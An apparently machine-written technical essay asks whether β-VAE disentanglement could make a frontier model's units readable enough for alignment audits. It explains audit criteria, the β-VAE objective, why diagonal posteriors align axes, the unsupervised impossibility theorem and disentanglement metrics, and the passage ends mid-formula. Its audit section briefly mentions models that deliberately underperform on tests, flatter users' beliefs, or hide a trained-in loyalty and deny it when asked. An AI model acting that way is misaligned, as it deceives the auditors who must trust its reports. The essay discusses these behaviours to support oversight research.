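# Can β-VAE-style disentanglement make the units of a frontier AI model interpretable enough to audit?

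## The question and what an audit would need

A β-variational autoencoder, or β-VAE, is a neural network that learns to compress pictures into a short list of numbers and rebuild the pictures from that list. A penalty during training pushes each number to track one property of the picture, such as the age of a face or the length of its hair. Researchers call the result a disentangled representation. It is appealing because each number has its own meaning, so a person can read it.

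Large AI models offer nothing so convenient. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to check such a model for harmful tendencies. Disentanglement looks like a possible way in, by an inference that has four steps:

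1. Single units of a β-VAE track factors that people can name.
2. Single face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys respond much as those units do.
3. So systems that learn well, whether brains or machines, may come to have readable units.
4. So an auditor could examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) by reading its units.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues argued for steps 1 and 2 in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021). They also argued for a piece of step 3, saying it was plausible that the part of the brain that recognises objects learns by disentangling. In DeepMind's announcement of the work, Higgins and colleagues added that the visual brain "can be understood at a single-neuron level". They did not extend the claim to machines in general, or to audits.

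Step 3 is the hardest to justify. A β-VAE's units are readable because of a deliberately added penalty, and language models are usually trained to predict text without such a penalty. Higgins and colleagues describe ordinary image classifiers, which learn very well, as spreading information across many units, so learning well can't be enough by itself to produce readable units. However, many interpretability researchers already assume that different networks converge on the same internal features. If a monkey and a small artificial network, which have very little in common, arrive at the same units, that is at least the kind of evidence we would expect if that assumption is right.

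### Units, and where a network keeps them

A unit is a number that a network computes for each input, and its activation is the value of that number for a particular input. If a unit in a face model tracks smiling, its activation might be 1.8 for a broad grin and −0.7 for a scowl. Reading a unit means giving it a description, such as "smiling", that is good enough for somebody to predict its activation from the photograph alone.

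An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from a smaller set of numbers, called latent units. A greyscale photograph 200 pixels square is a list of 40,000 numbers. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces these to, say, 50 latent units, and the second half, the decoder, reconstructs the photograph from them. Training needs no labels because the target output is the original photograph. The decoder also makes the units easy to inspect, because an auditor can increase one, hold the other 49 fixed, and see what changes in the picture.

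But nothing in this plain setup makes individual latent units readable. Suppose the faces in a dataset differ only in age, $a$, and width, $w$. An autoencoder with two latent units could store $a$ in one and $w$ in the other, but it could just as well store $a+w$ and $a-w$. The decoder could still recover both factors, though neither unit would correspond to anything a person would name. The β-VAE's penalty is meant to produce the first arrangement.

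Most language models use a different design, the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between tokens. Another part, the MLP layer (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately.

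In a simplified example, the stream has three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model, and for the token "Paris" they are (2, −1, 0.5). One unit of an MLP layer multiplies these by weights fixed in training, say (1, 0, −2), and adds the results to get 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. It then applies a nonlinearity, which in the simplest case turns any negative total into zero. This total is positive, so the activation is 1. The unit multiplies the activation by a second set of weights, say (0, 3, 0), and adds the product to the stream, which becomes (2, 2, 0.5). If the total had been −1.5, the activation would have been 0 and the unit would have added nothing. In a language model, "neuron" here means a hidden unit of this kind, and its value is the activation after the nonlinearity.

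There is more reason to read the neurons one by one than the numbers in the residual stream. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture singles out the neurons as a set of axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream has almost no privileged basis. Other components read it and write to it through weighted sums, so an engineer could mix its numbers, as $a+w$ and $a-w$ mix age and width, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get practically the same behaviour. There is therefore little reason to expect any single number in the stream to mean something. Another option is to train a second network on the activations and read its units, known as features, in the hope of undoing superposition (the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons).

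### One cell or many

Neuroscientists were arguing about whether single neurons represent single concepts long before language models existed. Sharkey and colleagues trace the early habit of inspecting single artificial neurons to the "neuron doctrine", which they credit to Cajal and Sherrington. The doctrine holds that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Its caricature is the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only for one's grandmother. Jerry Lettvin coined the phrase around 1969, and people at first used it mostly as a joke or a straw man, although Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier.

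On the rival view, meaning belongs to groups of cells. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, define it as the belief that "the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation", and find forerunners in the 1940s and 1980s. Sherrington also coined the phrase "million-fold democracy" for the idea that complex thought comes from many cells acting together. The standard example is reaching. *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices* explains that single cells in a monkey's motor cortex respond to the direction of arm movement, but that predicting where the arm will go requires pooling many of them.

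Population researchers therefore plot the activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment as a single point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A recording of a hundred neurons gives a point in a hundred dimensions. The experimenter looks for a direction in which the point moves when, say, the animal's attention shifts. Ebitz and Hayden stress that cells with no obvious preference of their own can contribute to such a direction. A researcher who examined the cells one by one would discard them.

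The macaque claim is a moderate version of the single-cell view. It concerns cells that track an attribute, such as age, and one such cell cannot describe a whole face. Both camps can therefore agree that representing a face takes many cells. They disagree about whether each cell makes sense alone. That has little to do with the amount of information, since the population in the sum-and-difference example can carry age and width equally well in either arrangement. Higgins and colleagues make the same point about the usual ways of comparing brains with models, which give the same score after any invertible linear remixing of the units. They therefore had to use a different kind of measure to study single cells.

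In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) report that neuroscientists have often found the activity profiles of individual neurons insufficient for understanding how a system computes. They urge AI researchers to study behaviour and populations alongside single units. The neuroscience evidence doesn't settle where an auditor of AI models should start, because an investigator with access to an artificial network can record every unit on any input and change any of them.

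### What counts as an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a "systematic, evidence-based process" in which a qualified party examines an organisation to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Such an audit covers the whole company, including its security and governance, and access to model internals is one of several things the paper recommends auditors have. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the narrower practice of alignment auditing as investigating AI systems "for hidden or unintended behaviors". It distinguishes black-box tools, which work through a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box tools, which inspect or modify its internal activations. From here on, "audit" means an alignment audit that uses a model's internal activations.

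Auditors have reason to look inside a model because its behaviour can mislead them. Sharkey and colleagues give the examples of a model that deliberately underperforms on a test and one that shapes its answers to fit the user's beliefs. Sheshadri and colleagues train hidden behaviours into models for auditors to practise on. One is a secret loyalty to a particular state, which may surface only in certain contexts and which the model does not admit to when asked. As a test case, suppose an auditor suspects a model of such a loyalty and tries to check by reading its units. What would have to be true for that reading to support a verdict?

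An audit would need four things: coverage, validity beyond the tested inputs, causal role and stability. The cases that follow are judged by these criteria, which overlap with checklists that interpretability researchers have drawn up for their own work. The checklist in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes behavioural coverage and stability across random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run). The one in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes robustness on held-out data, causal interventions and stability across seeds.

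### The four requirements

Coverage means that the readable units account for most of what the model does. How much this matters depends on the verdict. One well-understood unit might be enough to show that the model has a secret loyalty, but to show that it has none, the auditor needs to know that the loyalty isn't in the unreadable part. Sharkey and colleagues similarly distinguish goals that require understanding only a few components from goals that require understanding the entire model. They suggest that an evaluation for unsafe tendencies may only require understanding the components active in worrying situations. That approach still requires knowing which situations those are.

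One common way to measure coverage is to replace the activations at some layer with whatever the readable units can reconstruct, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Write $L_{\text{full}}$ for the prediction error (the "loss") of the intact model, $L_{\text{read}}$ for the loss with only the readable part in place, and $L_{\text{cut}}$ for the loss with that layer's activations deleted. Then

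$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{cut}} - L_{\text{read}}}{L_{\text{cut}} - L_{\text{full}}}.$$

If the three losses were 3.0, 3.3 and 9.0, the readable units would recover 5.7 out of 6.0, or 95%. A high score is necessary for clearing a model but far from sufficient, because it is an average over ordinary text, and a loyalty that affects one conversation in a hundred thousand barely changes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an explanation of average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only under unusual or adversarial prompts.

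A description also has to hold for inputs that nobody used in writing it. In the macaque work, the experimenters chose the pictures, which were centred, front-facing faces in normal light. "Age" may describe a cell very well for pictures like these. A language model takes any text, and an auditor who has labelled a unit "diplomacy" after reading fifty news articles has a hypothesis about news articles. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has regularly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions, and propose a simple check of whether the description makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. How demanding this check is depends on the inputs. Fifty more news articles would technically be held-out data, but they would give little evidence about the unit's activation in a chat about trade policy or in computer code. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends stress tests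 on families of prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms, which is closer to what an audit needs.

An audit would also need each unit to have a causal role, meaning that changing the unit changes behaviour in the way its description predicts. A unit can track something without affecting behaviour. Ebitz and Hayden make this point about the brain, where an experimenter can decode the value of an option from signals in many regions, but those signals might either drive the choice or be a by-product of making it. For AI models, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish features that recognise deception, which a model needs when it reads a spy novel, from mechanisms that cause deception.

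The tests here are interventions. Ablation switches a unit off or fixes it at its average value. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. For example, an auditor could insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For the suspected loyalty, switching off the unit should remove the favouritism without affecting the model's knowledge of that state's geography. If the model starts producing nonsense, the auditor has learned that the unit matters, but not whether "loyalty" was the right name for it. Interventions can also put a network in conditions that did not occur in training, so odd results need careful interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a merely correlational alarm is useful, since an alarm that goes off for both recognising and causing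 deception will still catch the second. That seems right for deciding where to look next, but a correlation is not enough to support a finding against a model.

Stability, finally, means that a second analysis finds the same units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula. Run the method $K$ times from different random seeds, write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between the features found in run $i$ and those found in run $j$, and average over all pairs of runs:

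$$S = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}.$$

If three runs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is their average, 0.7. The requirement applies differently to neurons and features. The neurons of a trained language model are fixed, so a second auditor will find the same neurons, and only the descriptions can differ. Features come from a second network that has to be trained, and a new training run may produce different ones. An average of 0.7 doesn't show whether the one feature the verdict depends on would appear again.

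*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) therefore scores each feature separately, by the probability that it reappears in an independently trained dictionary. It also considers why a feature might fail to reappear. The new dictionary may lack that direction altogether, or the second run may have divided the same region of activation space along different axes, as with $a+w$ and $a-w$. In the second case, all the information is still there, but the second auditor has no unit that would confirm the first auditor's finding.

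## How β-VAE makes single latent units track single factors

Checking whether a unit tracks a factor is easiest when the pictures are built from known factors. In *β-VAE*, the paper that introduced the method, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) generated 737,280 black-and-white pictures for this purpose, each 64 pixels square and showing a heart, an oval or a square. The pictures cover every combination of the 3 shapes with 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Training used only the pixels, without labels for these five factors. The dataset, which later papers call dSprites, became a standard test.

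### From a picture to a code and back

The encoder in this experiment takes the 4,096 pixels of a picture, passes them through two layers of 1,200 units each, and outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of ten latent units. The activation that goes on to the decoder is a random draw around that mean:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If a unit's mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.1, the decoder will usually receive something between 0.6 and 1.0, and it has to produce a decent picture from any of these values. Its output is a probability, for each pixel, that the pixel is white. When researchers read the units after training, they usually ignore the noise and take $\mu$ as the activation.

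The posterior, $q(z|x)$, is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for a picture $x$. The prior, $p(z)$, is a fixed reference distribution in which all ten units are independent standard Gaussians.

### The objective

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to maximise, on average over the pictures,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\ln p(x|z)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

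The expected log-likelihood, on the left, measures how well the decoder reconstructs the picture. If a pixel is white and the decoder gave white a probability of 0.9, that pixel contributes ln 0.9, or about −0.11. A probability of 0.5 would contribute about −0.69. These contributions are summed over the picture's pixels and averaged over the noise in the code. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior and is zero when they are identical. It is given here in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

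Higgins and colleagues derive the formula from a constrained problem, which is to reconstruct the pictures as well as possible while keeping the divergence below some limit $\kappa$. The usual way to handle such a constraint is to move it into the objective with a multiplier:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\ln p(x|z)] - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)) - \kappa\big).$$

Because $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are non-negative, dropping the term $\beta\kappa$ from $\mathcal{F}$ gives a lower bound, $\mathcal{L}$. The multiplier $\beta$ weights the divergence against the log-likelihood, so at $\beta = 4$, an extra nat of divergence raises $\mathcal{L}$ only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 4 nats. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE).

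### What one unit costs

The posterior and the prior both treat the units separately, so the divergence is a sum with one term per unit. Each term is the average of $\ln q(z) - \ln p(z)$ over draws from the posterior. For the two Gaussians,

$$\ln q(z) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \ln p(z) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \frac{z^2}{2}.$$

The average of $(z-\mu)^2$ is $\sigma^2$, and the average of $z^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. Substituting these and subtracting gives the cost of one unit for one picture:

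$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma^2\right).$$

An unused unit has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, so its KL penalty is ½(0 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0. The decoder receives pure noise from it and learns to ignore it. For an informative unit with σ = 0.1, the penalty is ½(0 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 1.81 nats, when its mean is 0, and 2.31 nats when its mean is 1. At β = 4, the larger penalty lowers the objective by 9.2. A unit that barely improves the reconstruction will therefore drift back towards μ = 0 and σ = 1.

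*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) splits the average KL penalty over a dataset into two parts: the information that the code carries about the picture, and the mismatch between the prior and the distribution of codes pooled across all pictures. If the informative unit's means follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.99 across the dataset, the pooled distribution matches the prior exactly and the mismatch is zero. The unit's average penalty of 2.30 nats is then all information. This is about 3.3 bits, roughly enough to tell ten positions apart.

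### Scarce information and blurred pictures

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) bases its explanation on this penalty on information. It treats each latent unit as a noisy channel and the whole code as a bottleneck. The penalty falls as the posteriors of different pictures overlap more, but then a code drawn for one picture may fit another picture better, and the decoder will reconstruct the wrong one. This mistake adds least to the reconstruction error when the two pictures are nearly the same, so a tight bottleneck favours codes in which similar pictures sit close together.

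One experiment illustrated this with pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two units, and a small change in either one moved the dot slightly. An ordinary VAE spread the same two factors over four units. Its code was smooth in most places, but at some points a tiny change in a unit made the dot jump or produced two dots.

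Burgess and colleagues also tested which factors a model encodes first when it can encode little information. They trained a simplified model on dSprites while raising the permitted divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position of the shape, as a blur. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the identity of the shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. This order makes sense when reconstruction error is summed over pixels, because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place gets nearly every pixel along its edges wrong. However, this model received the true factors as its input, each with its own adjustable noise. The experiment therefore shows which factors are worth encoding at a given limit on divergence, but not that a network starting from pixels would give each factor its own unit.

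The β-weighted penalty also explains why β-VAE images are blurry. Higgins and colleagues found that raising β often improved disentangling but lost fine detail, and sometimes whole factors, particularly those that change few pixels. This limits coverage, because a factor that changes few pixels, such as the direction of someone's gaze in a photograph, may matter a lot to the viewer. Disentangling also gets worse if β is raised too far. Once the code has room for fewer factors than the data contain, the units have to mix factors again.

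Burgess and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. They replaced the fixed β with a penalty on any departure from a target divergence, and raised the target gradually from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. On a coloured version of dSprites, this produced separate units for position, size, shape, rotation and colour, with reconstructions that were hard to tell from the originals. The trade-off is therefore less strict than the 2017 results suggested, at least for simple pictures.

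### Why the code lines up with the axes

None of this explains why one factor should end up in one unit. In the earlier example, switching from age and width to their sum and difference amounts, with suitable scaling, to rotating the code by 45° and changing a sign. The prior fits both arrangements equally well, because the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians stays the same under any rotation or change of sign.

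The units align with single factors because of a simplification in the encoder. It outputs one standard deviation per unit but no correlations between the errors in different units, so the covariance of its posterior is diagonal. Burgess and colleagues suspected that this caused the alignment, and Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) worked out the mechanism in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The alignment was an "accident" because engineers had presumably chosen diagonal posteriors for computational convenience.

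The effect is easiest to calculate at β = 1, where the objective has an equivalent form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

Here $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the distribution of codes that the prior and the decoder together imply for the picture. If we rotate the codes by 45° and build the opposite rotation into the decoder, $\ln p(x)$ stays the same. The true posterior rotates with the codes, but a diagonal posterior can't rotate with it.

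Take a picture whose true posterior has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. The picture fixes one coordinate to within about 0.1 and gives no information about the other. The encoder can match this exactly with σ = 0.1 and σ = 1, so the KL term above is zero. After the rotation, the matrix of precisions is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 50.5 & 49.5 \\ 49.5 & 50.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

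The encoder has no way to express the 49.5s. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the best diagonal fit to a Gaussian keeps the diagonal of the precision matrix and drops the rest. Each unit then has a precision of 50.5, or σ ≈ 0.14, although the true uncertainty in each unit taken alone is now about 0.71. By their formula, the remaining divergence is half the logarithm of the ratio between the determinants of the fitted and true precision matrices. These are 50.5² and 50.5² − 49.5² = 100, so the loss is

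$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{50.5^2}{100} \approx 1.62 \text{ nats}.$$

That is a large loss for a single picture, not far below the informative unit's 1.81 nats. Training can avoid it by rotating the code back into alignment with the axes.

If both precisions are 100, the rotated matrix still has 100s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the diagonal fit is perfect at every angle. As far as this mechanism goes, the choice of axes is then arbitrary, and so is the meaning of each unit.

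Rolínek and colleagues approach the same effect from the decoder's side. In their example, a decoder has two latent units and three outputs. One unit has weights 4, −3 and 5, so noise in it changes the outputs a lot, and the other has weights 1, 1 and −1. With a fixed total budget of precision, the lowest achievable error is 24.5, reached by keeping the influential unit precise and letting the other be noisy. If the latent axes are rotated by 45°, both units are influential and neither can be left noisy, so the lowest achievable error rises to 52.4. More generally, they show that the pressure favours decoders in which different units change the picture in perpendicular directions. This means that if we multiply the change due to one unit by the change due to another, pixel by pixel, the products sum to zero. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most,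 picks its axes in much the same way.

### What β adds

If the diagonal posterior selects the axes, it is less obvious what β is for. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, derives a formula for the best posterior covariance that helps here. If the decoder is roughly linear near the picture, the formula reduces to

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta v} J^\top J,$$

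where $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the precision matrix, $v$ is the variance that the model assumes for pixel noise, and $J$ lists how much each pixel changes with each unit. A larger β means lower precision, so the posteriors widen. In the rotation example, the precision of 100 is 1 + 99. At β = 4, with the same decoder, it falls to 1 + 99/4 = 25.75. The rotated code then misses the best posterior by only 0.97 nats, but the objective multiplies this by 4, for a total loss of about 3.9. Misalignment has become more than twice as expensive. In practice the decoder changes with β as well, so this is only an illustration.

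Allen gives a related reason why a higher β helps. The pressure towards perpendicular effects acts only in the parts of the code space that the posteriors cover. A higher β widens the posteriors, so they cover more of that space and overlap more, but it also blurs the reconstructions. Allen therefore started training on dSprites with β = 1 and reduced it to 0.001, and obtained both sharp reconstructions and good disentangling.

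### Removing the diagonal constraint

Several experiments test this account by removing the diagonal constraint on the posterior and changing nothing else in the model. When Rolínek and colleagues gave a β-VAE a full covariance matrix, its disentanglement score on dSprites, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.33 to 0.12. A plain autoencoder scored 0.09. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the diagonal posterior with a far more flexible one. Over ten training runs, the average score on a different disentanglement measure fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a dataset of simple rendered scenes. Allen found that disentanglement broadly increased with β when posteriors were diagonal, but found no clear trend when they were not.

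This is good evidence that the diagonal posterior matters, but weaker evidence that β-VAE works well, because 0.33 and 0.19 are low scores. Higgins and colleagues had reported 99% on dSprites, but they used their own measure and discarded the lower half of their scores to exclude failed runs. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proves that rotating the code leaves the β-VAE objective unchanged. The proof allows the encoder a general covariance matrix, so it is compatible with the diagonal account. The paper also reports no gain from raising β on dSprites, using yet another measure, and this result is harder to reconcile with the others.

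The rotation example also doesn't explain why the 2017 model had separate units for horizontal and vertical position on dSprites. In the capacity experiment by Burgess and colleagues, the two factors always received equal shares of the information. This looks like the case of equal precisions, in which the axes should be arbitrary.

The prior may be the missing reason. Simon and colleagues imagine a ball equally likely to be anywhere on a field. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, but on a square field its coordinates along the two diagonals are not, because a ball at either end of one diagonal must be at the midpoint of the other. The positions in dSprites also fill a square, and the prior favours independent units. They conclude that disentangling needs both the independent prior and the diagonal posterior. They point out that normalising flows, a family of models trained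 with the same kind of prior but no such posterior, do not generally disentangle.

Both pressures depend on the data. Locatello and colleagues prove that disentangling without labels is impossible unless the model and the dataset both have helpful structure. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) identifies that structure in the standard test datasets dSprites and 3DShapes, where the factors happen to line up with the directions in which neighbouring pictures vary most. Zietlow and colleagues altered every picture slightly, changing these directions but keeping the factors intact. The leading VAE-based methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method of a different type did as well as before. A β-VAE unit therefore tracks a direction of variation in pixels, which is a factor with a human name only if the dataset has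 the right structure.

More recent work suggests that β-VAE's special penalty may be unnecessary. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes a simpler method, which trains a plain autoencoder and then uses independent component analysis (ICA) to linearly remix the units so that they are as independent as possible. On standard tests with synthetic pictures, this method did better on average than β-VAE and two other specialised models. ICA applied directly to pixels had done badly in the 2017 comparison, so the autoencoder's compression presumably accounts for much of the method's success. This is encouraging for auditing because a network that wasn't trained to be readable might still yield readable units afterwards.

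### How a traversal gives a unit its name

Training doesn't label a β-VAE's units, so a researcher has to find out what each one tracks, usually with a latent traversal. She encodes one picture, called the seed, and records the mean of each unit. She then sets one unit to a series of values from −3 to 3, holds the others fixed, and decodes each code to get a row of pictures. If the shape grows from left to right and nothing else changes, she calls the unit "size".

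In the 2017 model with β = 4, unit 6 moved the shape horizontally, unit 2 moved it vertically, unit 1 changed its size, and units 5 and 7 rotated it. Higgins and colleagues also did the reverse, feeding in pictures and recording each unit's mean. For example, they averaged a unit's mean at each of the 1,024 positions over all shapes, sizes and rotations. In the ordinary VAE, every unit but one mixed at least two factors.

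Even here, where the true factors are known, the units' names need qualifying. None of the five named units stands for shape. A simple classifier given the whole code could identify the shape only 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The rotation units also behave differently for each shape. Their activation repeats after a full turn for the heart, a half turn for the oval and a quarter turn for the square, which matches the shapes' symmetries. As a result, nobody can convert the activation into an angle without knowing the shape. On photographs of celebrities, one traversal ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, so neither "age" nor "gender" would be an accurate name for that unit.

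A traversal also leaves several things unchecked:

- **The encoder.** A traversal shows what a unit does to the picture, whereas an auditor who reads a unit needs to know what in the picture sets its activation. A unit that only changes size when the decoder uses it might still take different values for hearts and squares of the same size. One remedy is to feed the altered pictures back through the encoder and see which units move. Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, developed tools for using interventions on the code to measure how latent units depend on one another.
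- **Other seeds.** The result holds for one setting of the remaining units. The jumps that Burgess and colleagues saw in the ordinary VAE occurred only in parts of the code space, and a traversal that started elsewhere could miss them.
- **Realistic combinations.** Locatello and colleagues found that the means of different units are often correlated, even when the noisy samples are not. Moving one unit while holding the rest still can therefore produce a code that no real picture would give. Sometimes the result is still sensible: Higgins and colleagues got an armchair on a round office-chair base, which did not exist in their data.

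Researchers name each unit by eye. With dSprites, they can check the name against the list of factors that generated the pictures. When Burgess and colleagues trained the same kind of model on pictures of chairs, the traversals were smooth, and each seemed to change one or a few qualities, such as viewing angle, size, or the style of the legs and back. But the researchers had no complete list of factors to check the names against, and they acknowledged that it was unclear what the right axes for chairs would be.

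## The 12,000-model test of whether disentanglement can be learned without labels

By 2019, β-VAE had several rivals, each with its own evidence of success. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared six methods in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. These were β-VAE, a variant by Burgess and colleagues that slowly raises the permitted divergence, and four methods that penalise dependence between units more directly (FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE). They trained each method on seven image datasets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten latent units and the same architecture. An extended version in 2020 added an eighth dataset, with real images of a robotic arm.

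The same paper contains the impossibility theorem mentioned earlier, which explains why no such method can succeed on every dataset.

### Why pictures alone can't settle the axes

The simplest case takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose age, $a$, and face width, $w$, are independent standard Gaussians, and rotate them by 45°:

$$u = \frac{a+w}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{a-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

Squaring and adding gives $u^2+v^2 = a^2+w^2$. A rotation also preserves areas, so the density of the new pair is

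$$\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(a^2+w^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2} = \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-v^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

This is a product of two standard Gaussian densities, so $u$ and $v$ are independent standard Gaussians as well.

Now suppose some process $g(a,w)$ turns an age and a width into a picture. We can define a second process that starts from $u$ and $v$:

$$\tilde g(u,v) = g\!\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2}, \frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

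It produces the same pictures with exactly the same frequencies. But raising $a$ by 1 with $w$ fixed raises both $u$ and $v$ by 0.71, so a code that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other. A method that uses only the pictures, however many there are, will give the same answer for both processes, so it must be wrong for at least one.

Non-Gaussian factors can also be remixed into new independent factors, but the remix may need to be curved. For the ball on a square field in the previous section, a plain rotation fails because the coordinates along the diagonals are not independent. But suppose age and width are independent and both uniform between 0 and 1. We can convert each to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. A face at (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82,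 0.82) at the end. Every step preserves independence, so the new pair is also uniform and independent.

Theorem 1 is the general version. For two or more independent factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$ with a density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and yet

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

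In other words, changing any one factor changes every unit of the remixed code.

The study's basic point dates from 1999, when Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence alone is not enough for nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. *Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) describes Hyvärinen and Pajunen's counterexample, which has the same three steps of converting, rotating and converting back. Locatello and colleagues credit the 1999 result and say their main new contribution is an explicit remix that entangles every factor with every unit.

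The theorem still allows methods to succeed in practice. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a method may naturally favour one solution over its remixes, as β-VAE does. The harder question is whether anyone can tell, without knowing the true factors, that this preference suits the dataset.

### How to score a code

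The study compared six measures of disentanglement. The oldest, from the 2017 β-VAE paper, uses pairs of pictures in which one factor is held fixed. It trains a simple classifier to guess the fixed factor from how much each unit differs within the pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, object that this measure does not check whether the units line up with the factors. That may partly explain why β-VAE did so much better on it than on the others.

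Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG) instead. The mutual information $I(z_j;v_k)$ is the number of bits of uncertainty about factor $v_k$ that knowing unit $z_j$ removes, and the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the uncertainty there was to begin with. For each of the $K$ factors, MIG compares the most informative unit with the runner-up:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{\text{best}};v_k) - I(z_{\text{next}};v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

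Suppose age and width each have four equally likely values, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best unit for age carries 1.6 bits about it and the next best carries 0.2, the gap for age is 1.4/2 = 0.7. If the figures for width are 1.0 and 0.6, its gap is 0.2. The MIG is the average of the two gaps, 0.45.

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, prefer to ask two questions separately: does each unit track only one factor, and does each factor sit in only one unit? They train a predictor of each factor from all the units and record $R_{ij}$, the importance of unit $i$ for predicting factor $j$. The disentanglement of unit $i$ is then

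$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}.$$

A unit with importance 0.9 for age and 0.1 for width scores only 0.53, which is fairly strict. The overall score is an average weighted by each unit's total importance, so unused units don't count. The completeness of factor $j$ is the same calculation down the other side of the table, with $N$ units:

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} \tilde P_{ij}\log_N \tilde P_{ij}, \qquad \tilde P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}.$$

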